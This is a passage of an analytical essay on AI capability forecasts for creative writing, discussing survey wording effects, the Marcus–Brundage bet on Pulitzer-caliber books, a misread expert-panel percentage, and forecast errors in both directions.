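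The gap between the columns is much larger than the change in either column over eight years. A machine that could do every task would seem able to do every job, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording. The form of the answer matters too. In 2023, people who named the year by which the chance of a machine doing all tasks would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave the chance for fixed years implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that producing a single date requires judgement, both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves. The dates for essays and bestsellers come from the same process. A change of a year or two between editions therefore means little, but a change of sixteen years is hard to explain by method when the question has barely changed.

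### The bet on Pulitzer-caliber books

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms they published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is about 91%. Both men have promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charity.

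The list includes following the plot of a new film, writing accurate obituaries, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting published proofs into a form a computer can check. Three other tasks require AI to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three, and if it completes only one, it must also complete all seven of the others.

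Brundage's chances therefore depend heavily on how strictly the judges read "caliber". Suppose, for illustration, that the tasks are independent and each of the seven easier ones has a 90% chance of success. If each prize-level task has a 30% chance under a generous panel, Brundage wins about 40% of the time. If a strict panel lowers that to 10%, he wins about 14% of the time with the same AI systems. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. They were more confident about reading, giving a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

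The full wording of the book task is "With little or no human involvement, write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction." Almost every part of it could cause an argument:

- The judges must decide whether the task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which the bet illustrates as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. They could rule for Brundage without anyone having produced such a book, and Marcus could reasonably ask how they know.
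- Ten person-weeks is a lot of time to spend on a book with "little or no human involvement". It presumably covers setting up the system. The terms don't say whether a person may also read 100 drafts and pick the best.
- "Caliber" sensibly avoids the question of whether a machine may enter for the prize. But it could mean as good as a typical winner, as good as the weakest winner, or good enough that a jury wouldn't laugh.
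- A prize-winning work of non-fiction often depends on interviews and unpublished documents. A model may write superbly and still fail because nobody gave it the facts.

Marcus and Brundage must both approve the judges, who have "broad discretion" and may take months. The two men have already amended the terms twice. Obituaries must now match the length and quality of those in The New York Times, and the proof task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers. These changes are fair because both men accepted them. They should also amend the terms of the book task, before either of them has seen the novels. They could, for instance, agree that five former prize jurors will read ten machine-written and ten shortlisted human novels without knowing which are which, and that the machine succeeds if a majority would shortlist at least one of its ten.

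One critic's predictions would be even harder to settle. *My AI Predictions for 2027* says that AI still won't be able to write clever prose or tell new, funny jokes "except by accident". Any clever paragraph could count as an accident. The prediction about prose would be easier to test if it set a rate, such as blind readers calling fewer than one paragraph in 20 clever. The critic also predicts that AI won't be writing "well-respected articles". That depends partly on whether readers know who wrote them, because people rate writing lower when they believe a machine wrote it.

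### A percentage that is easy to misread

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular survey of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question is about a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance, but after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum it corrected the wording in its report and in the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

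In the corrected version, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that the world in 2030 is closest to the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one. These are forecasts of how a vote will split, so they don't show how likely the experts think it is that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The average would be 23% if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose it, but also if every expert thought there was a 23% chance that everyone would and a 77% chance that nobody would.

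The scenario also groups novels with cancer cures and software. In 2030, a panellist might choose "rapid" because of the cures even if the novels are poor, so the 23% is no guide to when machines will write prize-worthy fiction.

### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating it. This is a good reason to expect benchmark scores to rise faster than that expert predicts.

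Others have expected far too much progress. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus was right. Three months after Musk's date, the best model scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, all of which people can solve. Musk runs an AI company, and Portfolio reports that the heads of the leading labs expect much more progress than the panel's median expert does. The experts would have corrected some of their errors on benchmarks by moving towards the lab heads' view, but they would have made a worse error by adopting Musk's.

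Surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are hopeful about the field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. That would make their forecast dates too early. On benchmarks, though, the panel's median expert has predicted dates that were too late, so knowing what kind of person made a forecast isn't enough to correct it.

We can't infer much about fiction from forecasts that were too early or too late in other subjects, because forecasters can be wrong in different directions about different subjects. In 2023, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a bestseller within ten years but thought it would take 22 years to routinely prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. If AI improves faster at tasks whose answers can be checked, they probably had the order backwards. In that case, making every date earlier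 because experts had been too cautious about mathematics would make the forecast for novels worse.
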